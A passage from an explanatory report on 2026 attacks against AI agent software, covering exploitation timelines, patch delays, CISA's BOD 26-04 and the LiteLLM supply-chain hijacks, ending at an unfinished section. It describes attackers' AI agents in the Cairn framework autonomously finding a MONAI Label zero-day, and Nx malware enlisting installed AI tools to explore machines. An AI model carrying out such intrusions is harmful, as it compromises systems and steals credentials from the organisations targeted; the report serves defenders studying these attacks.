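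Attacks on Langflow continued over the summer. Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 34* (2026) reported in August that attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-9198, which lets people without an account run code on the server. On 1 September, Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reported that attackers were also exploiting CVE-2026-0768. At least six Langflow flaws have had known attacks in about sixteen months, including these two and the two in CISA's catalogue from 2025 and March 2026.

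In early September CISA added seven flaws to its catalogue of exploited flaws, including some in LiteLLM, Starlette (the web library that LiteLLM relies on) and the workflow tool Kestra, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). CISA has since added at least one more AI product, including MONAI Label, a server for labelling medical images, on 23 November, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026).

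Four of these flaws have public dates for both their listing and their first known attack. GCVE's *CVE-2026-39987* (2026) gives the listing date for the Marimo flaw.

| Flaw | First known attack, 2026 | Added to CISA's catalogue | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 18 March | 25 March | 7 days |
| Marimo, CVE-2026-39987 | 9 April | 23 April | 14 days |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | 26 April | 8 May | 12 days |
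| MONAI Label, CVE-2026-133968 | 8 to 10 September | 23 November | about 75 days |

Studies that date exploitation by CISA's listing, as Lbath and colleagues did, would date each of these attacks at least a week too late. An operator who waits for the listing loses the same amount of time.

### MONAI Label and the attackers' own agents

MONAI Label resembles a model server, though it is not agent software. Radiologists and researchers connect to it from their image viewers, and it runs AI models that help them outline organs or tumours on scans. Suriq, which sells security monitoring, reports in *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) that login is off by default and that the project's documentation warns against exposing the server to the internet.

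The attack became known because the attacker left a server without a password. Amazon's threat intelligence team found the server on 10 September 2026. It was running Cairn, an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out penetration tests, and Amazon could read the operator's instructions and everything the agents had done. The operator had given the agents a list of machines at universities in East Asia and told them to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands. The agents planned and carried out the attacks (Greig, 2026, *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*). Amazon has moderate confidence that the operator is linked to China.

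Most of the campaign failed. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, the agents spent 16 hours and 148 steps trying to get into one university's database and failed. They tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations on another university's server and failed again.

A third target was running MONAI Label. The agents mapped the program's functions and found a path traversal flaw in how it stored uploads. They were writing files to the server about 11 minutes after they started mapping.

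The agents took full control of the server only in a later session, according to Reed (2026) in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, though some headlines implied that they did so in those 11 minutes. Amazon is highly confident that the flaw was a zero-day, because it found no earlier advisory, fix or mention of it. The operator later gave the agents a route into a second university that ran the same software. Amazon believes, but has not confirmed, that the attacker had broken in there the same way, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026).

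The fix took much longer than the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 to 10 September | The agents attack the universities |
| 19 October | The maintainers put a correction in the public code |
| 18 November | They publish an advisory that lists no fixed version |
| 20 November | Amazon describes the attack, and the CVE record appears |
| 22 November | Version 0.8.6 comes out with the correction |
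| 23 November | CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue |
| 25 November | Version 0.8.8 closes two more critical flaws |
| 26 November | Deadline for US federal agencies |

A patched release therefore exists now, but none did when The Hacker News reported the attack on 21 November. The newest version on PyPI was then 0.8.5, from 2024. Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026) also gives 0.8.6 as the version that fixes the flaw. Suriq advises operators to upgrade straight to 0.8.8, because 0.8.6 leaves the two other critical flaws unfixed.

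Attackers began exploiting the flaw about ten weeks before both the advisory and the release that fixed it. For 34 of those days, the fix was in the public code, where a skilled reader could have worked out the flaw, but ordinary users had no release to install. Even an operator who installed every new version within an hour would have been exposed the whole time.

Honeypot figures can miss attacks like this one. Sysdig usually sets up a honeypot in response to an advisory, and there was none here, so its usual method could not have recorded the attack. If the operator had put a password on the Cairn server, the flaw might still be unknown, or might have been recorded later with a normal-looking positive delay.

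The 11 minutes are also a best case. They exclude the many hours the agents spent on other targets, and the server required no login and had a simple flaw in how it handled file names. But the agents needed no advisory, public exploit code or specialist to choose the next step. An attacker who can run them cheaply against hundreds of little-known AI servers could accept a high failure rate.

### How typical are the fast cases?

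Sysdig sells software that detects attacks on running systems, and its reports recommend such detection as a main defence when patches come too late. The company therefore has more reason to publish cases in which attackers arrived quickly than cases in which a honeypot went untouched for months. This doesn't make its timings wrong, since the reports give times to the minute and describe the traffic in detail.

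Sysdig's five cases don't show the growing trend of rapid exploitation that it describes. The delays were 20, 10, 13, 36 and 4 hours, in order of the cases' database entries from March to May, and the 4-hour case was only a probe. For the longer trend, Sysdig cites the Zero Day Clock, a project that puts the median time to exploit at 771 days in 2018 and only hours in 2024. Unfinished years may exaggerate the fall in that series, as they may in Flashpoint's averages.

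Honeypots are also easier to reach than most real installations. They have no firewall and sit on well-known cloud providers that scanners routinely check. A company that runs Langflow on an internal network may never receive the request that a honeypot gets within a day. The delay can also be longer on honeypots than on real servers, because a careful attacker with a valuable method will avoid machines that look like traps. The honeypot delay is most useful as a warning to people whose servers face the internet, for whom waiting a day to patch can be too long.

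Obscurity gives a project little protection. PraisonAI had about 7,100 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, and LMDeploy had about 7,800, while Langflow had 145,000. Someone attacked or probed each of them within a day of its flaw being listed in GitHub's database. The five cases show that attackers sometimes look for obscure projects as quickly as for famous ones, but they can't establish Clark's conclusion that attackers' tools now cover the whole range of AI software.

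No source gives the share of AI advisories that lead to an attack, but published counts allow a rough estimate. Costa counted 347 advisories for AI tools written in Python in the first half of 2026. Sysdig detected attacks on five Python programs with advisories from that period, which would be 1.4 per cent of the total. This estimate is too low because other companies also detect attacks.

Dividing VulnCheck's 28 AI entries by the same 347 advisories gives 8 per cent, which is probably too high because VulnCheck's list includes products that aren't Python packages, such as n8n and Ollama, and Costa's count doesn't. In the earlier data from Shifat and colleagues, Python accounted for 162 of 295 advisories. If that proportion still held, there would have been about 630 AI advisories in all languages, and 28 would be 4.4 per cent of them.

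Some of the 28 are also likely to be old flaws. In VulnCheck's whole list, 30 per cent of flaws are more than a year old, and removing the same share of the 28 lowers the estimate to about 3 per cent.

Probably a few per cent of AI advisories have a known attack. The final share will be higher, because attackers will use some of the newer flaws later and some attacks stay hidden. The estimate is above VulnCheck's general ratio of 1.4 per cent, but the methods differ too much to show that attackers prefer AI products. VulnCheck divides by every CVE record, including those for software that hardly anyone runs, and PraisonAI's many advisories strongly affect the AI figure.

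VulnCheck's data also does not suggest that AI flaws are attacked unusually early. The company compared ten categories of technology, including AI, and did not name AI among the four attacked fastest. The data included only 28 AI entries, so a few more early attacks could have changed AI's position.

A product's own history may be more useful to an operator than an average. VulnCheck's 28 entries cover only 18 products or vendors, and some appear repeatedly. Attackers who have learned how Langflow stores its keys can reuse that knowledge with every new flaw that lets them in. Six Langflow flaws have been attacked since the spring of 2025. For someone who runs Langflow on a public server, that is a strong reason to patch quickly, and it outweighs any reassurance from an average across hundreds of projects.

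## How long do operators leave agent software unpatched?

Organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws that attackers were already using, up from 32 the year before, according to the 2026 breach report from the US telecoms company Verizon. Figures for agent software are scarcer, but in a scan of the workflow tool n8n, almost half of its public installations were still on a vulnerable version 52 days after the fix came out.

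### What Verizon's 43 days measure

Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report combines data from police forces, incident response firms and security companies. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that this period preceded the latest advances in AI models.

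The patching figures cover more than 13,000 organisations and the flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. Organisations fully fixed 26 per cent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. They partly fixed another 58 per cent and did not fix the remaining 16 per cent, according to Blizine (2026). Because partial fixes are counted separately, a flaw presumably counts as fully fixed only once the organisation has patched every affected machine.

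Verizon measures patching time from when a scanner detects the flaw on the organisation's network, which is often some time after the fix was released. The time from release to deployment is longer in those cases. The figures also omit any installation that no scanner finds.

The 43-day median almost certainly covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing. If they finished only a quarter, most flaws had no completion date, so the median can't describe the typical flaw.

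### Why Qualys gets nine days

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* reports a much shorter median of nine days from detection to fix. Qualys sells vulnerability scanners and supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records.

Most of the difference comes from what each company counts. Qualys treats every flaw on every machine as a separate case. Suppose a company patches 95 of its 100 affected machines after nine days and the last five after 43. The median across machines is nine days, but the company takes 43 days to fix the flaw completely.

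The difference in counting also explains why organisations fixed 91 per cent of the cases Qualys counted in 2025 but only 26 per cent of the flaws Verizon counted. If each machine had a 91 per cent chance of being patched, independently of the others, a company with 14 affected machines would have a 27 per cent chance of patching them all. Verizon's stricter count is more useful for judging whether an attacker can still get in. For a company with a single LiteLLM gateway, the two methods give the same result.

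Qualys' nine-day figure also leaves out cases still unfixed when the study ended, about 47 million of 527 million. To include them, Qualys tracked the share of all cases still open at set times after CISA listed a flaw. Qualys counts its years from November to October.

| Days after CISA's listing | Still open, 2024 | Still open, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
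| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The 2025 median for fixed cases was 13 days from CISA's listing. Including unfixed cases would raise it to roughly 16 days, so their exclusion explains little of the gap between Qualys's and Verizon's figures.

Both companies blame the worse results in 2025 on volume. CyberScoop reports that the median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch, up from 11. Qualys counted 78 per cent more cases than in 2024. Abbasi (2026) argues in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that defenders worked as fast as before but had far more to do.

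The growth in work is well documented, but the claim about speed has weaker support. It rests on a median that stayed at nine days and a mean that fell from 32 to 23.6 days. Both leave out unfixed cases, so the mean can fall because more of the slowest cases are still open. Qualys also sells the automated patching it recommends.

Medians are also a poor guide to total exposure. Qualys measures exposure in machine-days, the number of vulnerable machines multiplied by the days each one stays vulnerable. For Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Windows support tool, the average organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines and accumulated about 33,000 machine-days. About 36 per cent of those machine-days came in the month before disclosure, when attackers were already using the flaw. Another 19 per cent came in the first 23 days after disclosure, when most of the patching took place. The remaining 44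 per cent came later, from a shrinking group of machines that still lacked the patch.

### Servers wait longer than laptops

Gateways, workflow tools and shared agent frameworks mostly run on servers, which organisations patch more slowly than laptops. In a set of 52 flaws, Qualys found median patch times below 14 days for laptops and similar devices, where patches usually install automatically. Median patch times for servers and network equipment were often months long.

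| Software with the flaw | What it does | Median days to fix | Mean days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | library for building web applications | 49 | 266 |
| Jenkins | automates the building and testing of software | 63 | 146 |
| Veeam | makes backups | 116 | 196 |
| WebLogic | runs business applications | 125 | 242 |

Jenkins is probably the closest of the four to a workflow tool, because it also runs code unattended and stores credentials for other systems. Spring is a library that runs inside other programs, like many parts of agent software. Its mean patch delay is more than five times the median, so a minority of applications must have kept the faulty version for a very long time.

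Operators sometimes had plenty of time to patch a flaw before attacks began. Attackers first used the WebLogic flaw 71 days after disclosure, but the average organisation took 242 days to fix it.

Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) compared product types and found that flaws in development tools had the highest share of machines left unpatched. Agent frameworks would count as development tools, but CISA had listed few of them by October 2025, so older products must account for most of the result.

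### What scans found for n8n

Some organisations scan the whole internet for particular programs and work out which version each machine is running. Repeated scans can show how quickly operators install a fix, but only on machines that can be reached from the public internet.

The best example is CVE-2026-21858, a flaw in n8n with the maximum severity score of 10, which let attackers without an account take over the server. The security company Cyera reported it to n8n's developers in November 2025, and they released the fix, version 1.121.0, on 18 November. Censys, which scans the internet, dates the public disclosure to 7 January 2026.

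The counts come from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks vulnerable machines. Cybersecurity Dive reports Shadowserver's first count, from the Friday after the disclosure, and TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue* gives the exact count from two days later.

| Date | Days after the fix | Event or count |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | 0 | n8n releases version 1.121.0 |
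| 7 January 2026 | 50 | The flaw becomes public |
| 9 January | 52 | More than 105,000 of over 230,000 public installations are vulnerable |
| 11 January | 54 | 59,559 are vulnerable |

For the first 50 days, operators had no public warning that the update was urgent. Even so, slightly more than half of the installations were on an unaffected version two days after the disclosure. Most operators of those unaffected installations had probably updated routinely or installed n8n recently. A few may have been running a version older than 1.65.0, which TechRadar gives as the first vulnerable version.

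The number of vulnerable installations then fell by 43 per cent over one weekend. Neither Cybersecurity Dive nor TechRadar explains the drop. Some operators must have reacted to the news, and a hosting company that runs n8n for many customers could have updated thousands of copies at once. A change in how Shadowserver identified vulnerable versions could also have lowered the count.

If the number of public installations stayed near 230,000, about a quarter of them were still vulnerable four days after the disclosure. Attacks on other agent software have begun within hours of a public notice, but in this case Cybersecurity Dive reported no evidence of attacks at the time.

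A later Shadowserver count can't be used to extend the decline, because it covers a different n8n flaw that affects different versions. According to Anti-Abuse, more than 24,700 public n8n installations were unpatched against CVE-2025-68613 in early February. This is the flaw whose EPSS score rose sharply within a month of publication. An attacker needs a login to use it, but Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* warns that the flaw in the earlier counts can supply that access.

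The totals are uncertain. Cybersecurity Dive also reports that Censys found just over 26,000 exposed n8n hosts, about a ninth of Shadowserver's total. The two organisations may define a host or an installation differently, or one of them may count the same server several times. The vulnerable share within a single scan is therefore more informative than a comparison of the totals.

### Exposed, vulnerable and open to attack

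An installation running a vulnerable version isn't always open to attack. In *The Ni8mare Test*, King (2026) checked the n8n installations of customers of the security company Horizon3 and found none open to attack through CVE-2026-21858, even those on vulnerable versions. The risk depends partly on setup, because operators can block the attack by restricting public forms and similar entry points. Horizon3's customers pay for security testing and may be more careful than most, so these results don't show that other installations were safe. Shadowserver's 59,559 is best read as an upper limit on the number of public installations that an attacker could have taken over that day.

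Some scans don't show which version a host is running. SecurityWeek reported that when CISA warned of attacks on Langflow in May 2025, Censys could see roughly 460 Langflow hosts on the internet, but it was unclear how many were vulnerable. Some of their operators may have installed the patched version, 1.3.0, the day it came out.

These scans also miss installations on internal networks, so they can't show whether operators usually patch those faster or slower than public ones. Operators may patch them more slowly because outsiders can't reach them directly, or faster because a company's own staff look after them.

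### Why updates stall

Pinned dependencies are a common cause of patch delays. Developers often write a library's exact version number into their project's configuration file so that every installation behaves the same way. The old version then stays in use until someone edits the file, even if a fix has been available for months.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, examined the libraries behind 52 open-source language models. Among projects with a file that lists their dependencies, 75.8 per cent listed at least one vulnerable version. The abstract doesn't mention that the figure covers only projects with such a file, so it appears to cover all 52. The number of projects behind the figure is unclear. The paper counts 30 with such a file, but 75.8 per cent matches 25 out of 33 and no whole number out of 30. Either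 way, fewer than half of the 52 are known to list a vulnerable library.

These projects contain models and the code to train or run them, not agent software. Many date from around 2021 or earlier, and their developers may have moved on to newer models. A listed library isn't necessarily dangerous, because the project may never use the faulty part.

The study's findings on repairs resemble the figures for organisations. When maintainers updated a library, half of the updates came within 11 days of a safe version's release. But only nine of the 52 projects had accepted any code change related to a vulnerability, so the 11-day figure covers only the few projects whose maintainers were paying attention.

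Containers can also keep old versions in place. A container image packages a program with its libraries, and restarting the container brings back the same versions. To install a fix, the operator has to download or build a new image and replace the running container. This can add a delay, as it did for the Langflow users who had to ask for an image of version 1.8.2. Censys lists internet-reachable Docker installations among the n8n deployments at highest risk.

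Some products contain their own copies of other projects' code. If a product includes LiteLLM as a library, for example, a fix to LiteLLM doesn't protect the product's users right away. The product's developers first have to adopt the new version, test it and publish their own release, which the operator then has to install. Operators who don't know that the product contains LiteLLM may ignore LiteLLM's security advisory.

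Fast-moving projects also mix security fixes with other changes. LiteLLM's April fix came in a release that could break monitoring dashboards. An operator ten versions behind has to deal with ten sets of changes at once, so skipping one update gives operators more reason to skip the next. Others wait on purpose, in case the new version is faulty or malicious.

Large organisations add their own delays. Qualys attributes its oldest unfixed cases to factors such as unclear ownership, old systems, limits on when staff may make changes, and a lack of automatic installation. Over the last twelve weeks of the year it tracked, the share of cases still open fell only from 9.7 to 9.0 per cent, which suggests that most of the people responsible for those machines had stopped trying to fix them.

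Security teams may not know that an installation exists, because a developer can set up an agent framework on a laptop or a cloud account in minutes without asking anyone. Verizon reports that the share of employees using "shadow AI", meaning AI tools their employer hasn't approved, has tripled to 45 per cent. Much of this use probably involves chatbots on the web, so the figure is a poor guide to how many unapproved agent servers exist.

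Verizon's and Qualys' patching figures don't include unknown installations. If such installations are more common for agent software than for established products, the figures make agent software look better patched than it is.

### The US government's three-day deadline

US civilian agencies have to patch within set deadlines. On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced two earlier orders with Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04. One of them was BOD 22-01, which created the KEV catalogue in 2021, and the other was BOD 19-02, which dealt with systems that are reachable from the internet. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the new deadlines depend on four questions:

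- Can outsiders reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system or only partial control?

Agencies must answer the question about outside access themselves. CISA publishes answers to the other three for each CVE number. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) describes the resulting deadlines as follows.

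| Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|
| 3 days, with a check for signs of a break-in | The flaw is in the KEV catalogue and gives total control |
| 3 days | Certain other dangerous combinations, such as an unlisted flaw that gives total control of a public system through an automated attack |
| 14 days | Most other KEV flaws and several high-risk combinations outside the catalogue |
| 60 days | Lower-risk cases, such as an automated attack that gives partial control of an internal system |
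| The next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors is present |

The deadlines are counted in calendar days, so a patch for a flaw listed on a Friday can be due on Monday (Carpenter, 2026, *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*). An agency can gain time by taking the system off the internet if that moves it into a slower category. For the most urgent cases, CISA's guidance is stricter than the deadline. It recommends that agencies assess a newly listed flaw within two hours, save evidence and install critical patches within a day, and report on any break-in within three days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

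The directive doesn't cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. It also doesn't generally bind private companies, and contractors have to follow it only if their contracts require it. Cloud providers that serve the government face matching rules through FedRAMP, the programme that approves their services. FedRAMP (2026) makes those rules mandatory from 7 December 2026 but gives providers with a correction plan until 7 March 2027.

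CISA recommends the same approach to everyone else. Its 1 December alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), refers all organisations to the directive after numerous incidents in which attackers used AI tools such as Cairn. The alert covers attacks on federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure.

Agencies don't have to follow the new deadlines until 7 December, so there are no compliance results yet. The old directive required agencies to report their progress but didn't penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek. Tenable reports that CISA has already found that 1 per cent of cases at a large civilian agency required a fix within three days, while over 60 per cent could wait for the next major upgrade.

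CISA had already set a three-day deadline under the old directive. Tenable describes that directive as giving agencies a flat 14 days for recent flaws, but CISA varied the deadline in practice. It allowed 21 days for a Langflow flaw listed in May 2025, 14 days for another Langflow flaw listed in March 2026, and three days for a LiteLLM flaw listed in May 2026.

In Qualys' 2025 data, organisations had fixed about 14 per cent of cases by the end of the day CISA listed the flaw and 32 per cent a week later, so fewer than a third would have met a three-day deadline. The directive concentrates on a small share of the work, which may let agencies fix those cases faster than Qualys' customers fixed cases across the whole catalogue.

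Even if agencies met every patching deadline, attackers would have time to exploit flaws first, because CISA lists a flaw only after it has evidence of attacks. Four AI products have public dates for both the first known attack and the listing. For these, a three-day deadline would have fallen between 10 days (Langflow) and about 11 weeks (MONAI Label) after that attack. At Langflow's deadline, no stable release would have included the fix.

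The three-day rule for unlisted flaws could start the patching deadline earlier. A flaw that lets strangers run code on a public Langflow server seems to be the kind the rule is meant for. But the rule relies on ratings that CISA attaches to CVE numbers, and many AI advisories have no CVE number. LiteLLM's CVE record came out only on the day of its KEV listing, so the rule would not have started the deadline any earlier. Carpenter adds that the ratings have not traditionally covered every flaw with a CVE number, and that few if any commercial scanners could use them when the directive came out.

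## When is installing the newest version itself a risk?

Twice in 2026, attackers published their own versions of LiteLLM under the project's name, and the operators who updated fastest were the most likely to install them.

Installing the newest version is a risk when an attacker has gained the power to publish a project's updates and uploaded a version containing hostile code. The code can then run wherever people install the update, so the attacker doesn't have to find affected machines, as they would to exploit a vulnerability. A firewall around the server won't keep the code out, because the operator's own installer downloads it.

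Most malware on PyPI arrives as new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). People have to install those packages by mistake, whereas a hijacked package already has users, many of whose systems fetch new versions automatically.

### How attackers took over LiteLLM's package in March

The attack on LiteLLM started with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that ran in the project's build pipeline, which automatically tests and publishes each version. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and the pipeline installed the bad version because it wasn't set to use a specific one. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which also held the long-lived keys for publishing LiteLLM. The compromised scanner could therefore read those keys, and the attackers used them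 to upload two versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process.

LiteLLM version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. The hostile code in 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. In 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started, even for a program that never used LiteLLM, according to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026).

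Both versions searched for server logins, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, then encrypted what they found and sent it to the attackers. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the second version also tried to install itself on other machines in the same Kubernetes cluster, a group of centrally managed servers that run containers.

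A mistake in the malware led to its discovery. Six minutes after the second upload, the code editor Cursor started a Model Context Protocol connector on the laptop of an engineer at FutureSearch, an AI company. The connector depended on LiteLLM and fetched the newest version, which contained the malware. Each Python process that the malware started ran the malware again, until the laptop had 11,000 processes and became extremely slow.

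The engineer restarted the laptop and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to investigate. Claude Code first concluded that the strange processes were harmless and probably its own, according to FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026). It found the malicious file about half an hour later. At 11:58 the engineer confirmed that PyPI was still offering the file and emailed its security team. The official advisory, which Openwall (2026) reproduces, credits Callum McMahon of FutureSearch with the report.

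PyPI received 13 reports and stopped further downloads by quarantining the package 1 hour 12 minutes after the first report. PyPI and the maintainers had deleted both versions by 16:00 UTC. Meanwhile, hundreds of bot accounts flooded the public GitHub discussion of the attack, making it harder for users to find useful information.

Sources disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. Dholakia and Jaffer give about 40 minutes and FutureSearch gives 46, but McMahon downloaded a copy 79 minutes after the first upload. PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes and says the first report came after 79 minutes. Counting from 10:39, that is 11:58, the same minute as McMahon's email, so PyPI's total is almost certainly right.

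The length of the window also explains most of the difference between the download counts. FutureSearch found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period. Both counts include automated builds, so neither measures the number of victims.

The security company CloudSEK later estimated that about 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines were exposed, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). CloudSEK describes these figures as a reconstruction that needs independent verification. The estimate includes more than three times as many pipelines as there were downloads, so many of the pipelines probably never fetched a malicious version directly from PyPI.

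PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the newest version. Many of these users may not have known that they used LiteLLM. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend on it directly, and 88 per cent of those allowed the malicious versions. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were protected because its developers had pinned each dependency to an exact version, a practice that often keeps old flaws in place.

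### The second LiteLLM attack and the one on Nx

LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline after March, but in October an attacker used the new pipeline to publish another malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that someone at the company put in a public repository in May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The team removed the file but didn't cancel the key.

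The agents used the tool to propose code changes on GitHub. To allow this, the company had given the tool a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of its GitHub organisation and had full control of every repository. On 10 October the attacker used the master key to get into the tool and took the token. A token restricted to proposing changes would have been far less useful to the attacker.

On 21 October the attacker made the release system take its code from a malicious repository. Each release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The team had relaxed that rule the same week to release bug fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker did both with stolen tokens. Jensen and Wang note that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

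The malicious LiteLLM version 1.107.0 was on PyPI for about 1 hour 43 minutes and available as a Docker image for about 2 hours 40 minutes. Operators who used the official image had been safe in March, but this time the image was malicious too. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Removing a package doesn't cancel stolen keys, so anyone who installed it still had to replace their keys.

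In an earlier attack, on 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of the JavaScript build tool Nx to npm, the JavaScript package index. According to Schneider in *Dependency cooldowns*, the malware tried to use AI command-line tools already installed on developers' machines to help it explore those machines. npm received a warning after 4 hours 12 minutes and removed the packages within another hour. By then, the malware had stolen passwords and keys from thousands of developers.

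### What a cooldown would have stopped

A cooldown is a rule against installing any version released less than a set number of days ago. When an operator asks for an update, the installer takes the latest version that is old enough. The wait gives researchers, security companies and the package index time to find and remove a malicious release.

Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* calculates that waiting 12 hours before installing a new version would have blocked the attacks on Nx and Axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests. It treats 12 hours as a bare minimum and gives one week as the common recommendation. A 12-hour wait would also have blocked both LiteLLM attacks and the attack on telnyx, a telephony library that attackers hijacked in March in the same campaign as LiteLLM.

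| Malicious release | Date | Time until removal or discovery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx | August 2025 | 4 to 5 hours | Schneider |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | PyPI |
| telnyx | March 2026 | 3 h 42 min | PyPI |
| Axios | March 2026 | about 3 hours | Datadog Security Labs |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | October 2026 | 1 h 43 min on PyPI, 2 h 40 min as a Docker image | Jensen and Wang |

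These are all popular packages, where many people are likely to notice a problem. A malicious release of an obscure connector might last much longer. According to *package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026), the software engineer William Woodruff found that eight of the ten attacks he examined had a window of less than a week. With so few cases, the true share of attacks with a window that short could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent, even if the ten were a random sample. Woodruff calculated that a 14-day cooldown would have stopped nine of the ten.

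insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, objects that nobody knows whether these figures would hold if cooldowns became standard. The March attack shows why they might not. McMahon found the malware because a connector installed it within minutes and it crashed the laptop. If everyone waited a week, fewer people would stumble on malware this way, and discovery would depend more on the researchers who scan new uploads. Attackers could also write malware that stays inactive until the cooldown is over, as the security specialist Vishal Agarwal warns in comments published by ReversingLabs.

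### A week without the fix

The more often an operator's systems update, the more the operator gains from a cooldown. Suppose a build system fetched the newest LiteLLM from PyPI once a day, at a random time. The malicious versions were available for about 2.5 hours in March and 1.7 hours in October, so the chance of fetching one was about 11 per cent in March and 7 per cent in October, or about 17 per cent for at least one over the year. A system that updated every hour would have fetched both, and one that updated weekly would have had about a 2.5 per cent chance of fetching at least one.

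The cost of waiting is easiest to see in the cases where attackers arrived quickly:

- For the LiteLLM login flaw in April, a seven-day cooldown would have been just short enough, ending the day before the first known attack. With a 14-day cooldown, the gateway would have stayed open for about six days after that attack.
- Attackers reached Marimo within ten hours of the flaw's listing in GitHub's database. If the fix came out at the same time as the listing, a seven-day cooldown would have left a public server open for more than six and a half days after the first attack.
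- Langflow's users already had to wait 27 days after the first attack for a stable release with the fix. A cooldown would have made it 34.

A week's cooldown can also break the government's patching rules. Federal agencies had four days to install MONAI Label's fix, so an agency with a seven-day cooldown would have missed the deadline by three days.

Most flaws in agent software have no known attack, so waiting a week to update usually does no harm. Waiting is most dangerous on servers that strangers can reach. A developer who uses LiteLLM only as a library on a laptop is at little risk from a flaw in the gateway's login check, but a malicious release could steal every key on the machine, so that developer is safer waiting a week. The operator of a public gateway faces both risks, and so has good reasons both to wait and to update quickly.

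### Letting security fixes through

Cooldown policies usually exempt security fixes. PyPI advises operators to combine a cooldown with a tool that scans for known vulnerabilities, and reports that the update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the cooldown for security updates by default. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages* describes a looser policy at a security company, where developers may choose a day-old version if it fixes a known flaw or adds something useful.

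An automatic exemption can only work once the tool has information that a release fixes a flaw. GitHub's central database listed the April LiteLLM flaw six days after the fix, so Dependabot's exemption would have shortened a seven-day cooldown by only about a day.

An exemption also gives attackers a way around the cooldown. Someone who controls a project's account can describe a malicious release as an urgent security fix, and a developer who trusts the release notes may install it at once. A tool that requires an entry in a reviewed database is harder to fool, but an attacker could still take advantage of a real advisory. Suppose an advisory names version 5.1 as safe and an attacker then publishes a malicious 5.2. A tool that installs the newest version, instead of the lowest one that contains the fix, would skip the cooldown and install the malware. Limiting the exemption to the exact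 version in the advisory would avoid this, if the advisory names the right one.

Waiting for an advisory may also be getting riskier. LiteLLM (2026) now assumes that attacks follow releases instead of advisories, because anyone can ask an AI model to compare two versions and identify what the developers fixed. When a critical flaw affected only gateways with an enterprise licence, the company tried giving those customers the fix first. It released the fixed version to them through a private package index on 6 October and to the public on 27 October.

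This gave customers up to three weeks to update before the fix became public. But the company struggled to make sure every customer knew about the fix and had installed it, and the secrecy lasted a week longer than planned. Private releases also get less outside scrutiny, so customers gain less by waiting to install them and have to rely more on the supplier's security. The enterprise customers who used the private version avoided the malicious release of 21 October. However, the attacker had access to all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories from 10 October, and could have read the unpublished fix if it was stored there.

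### What a valid signature proves

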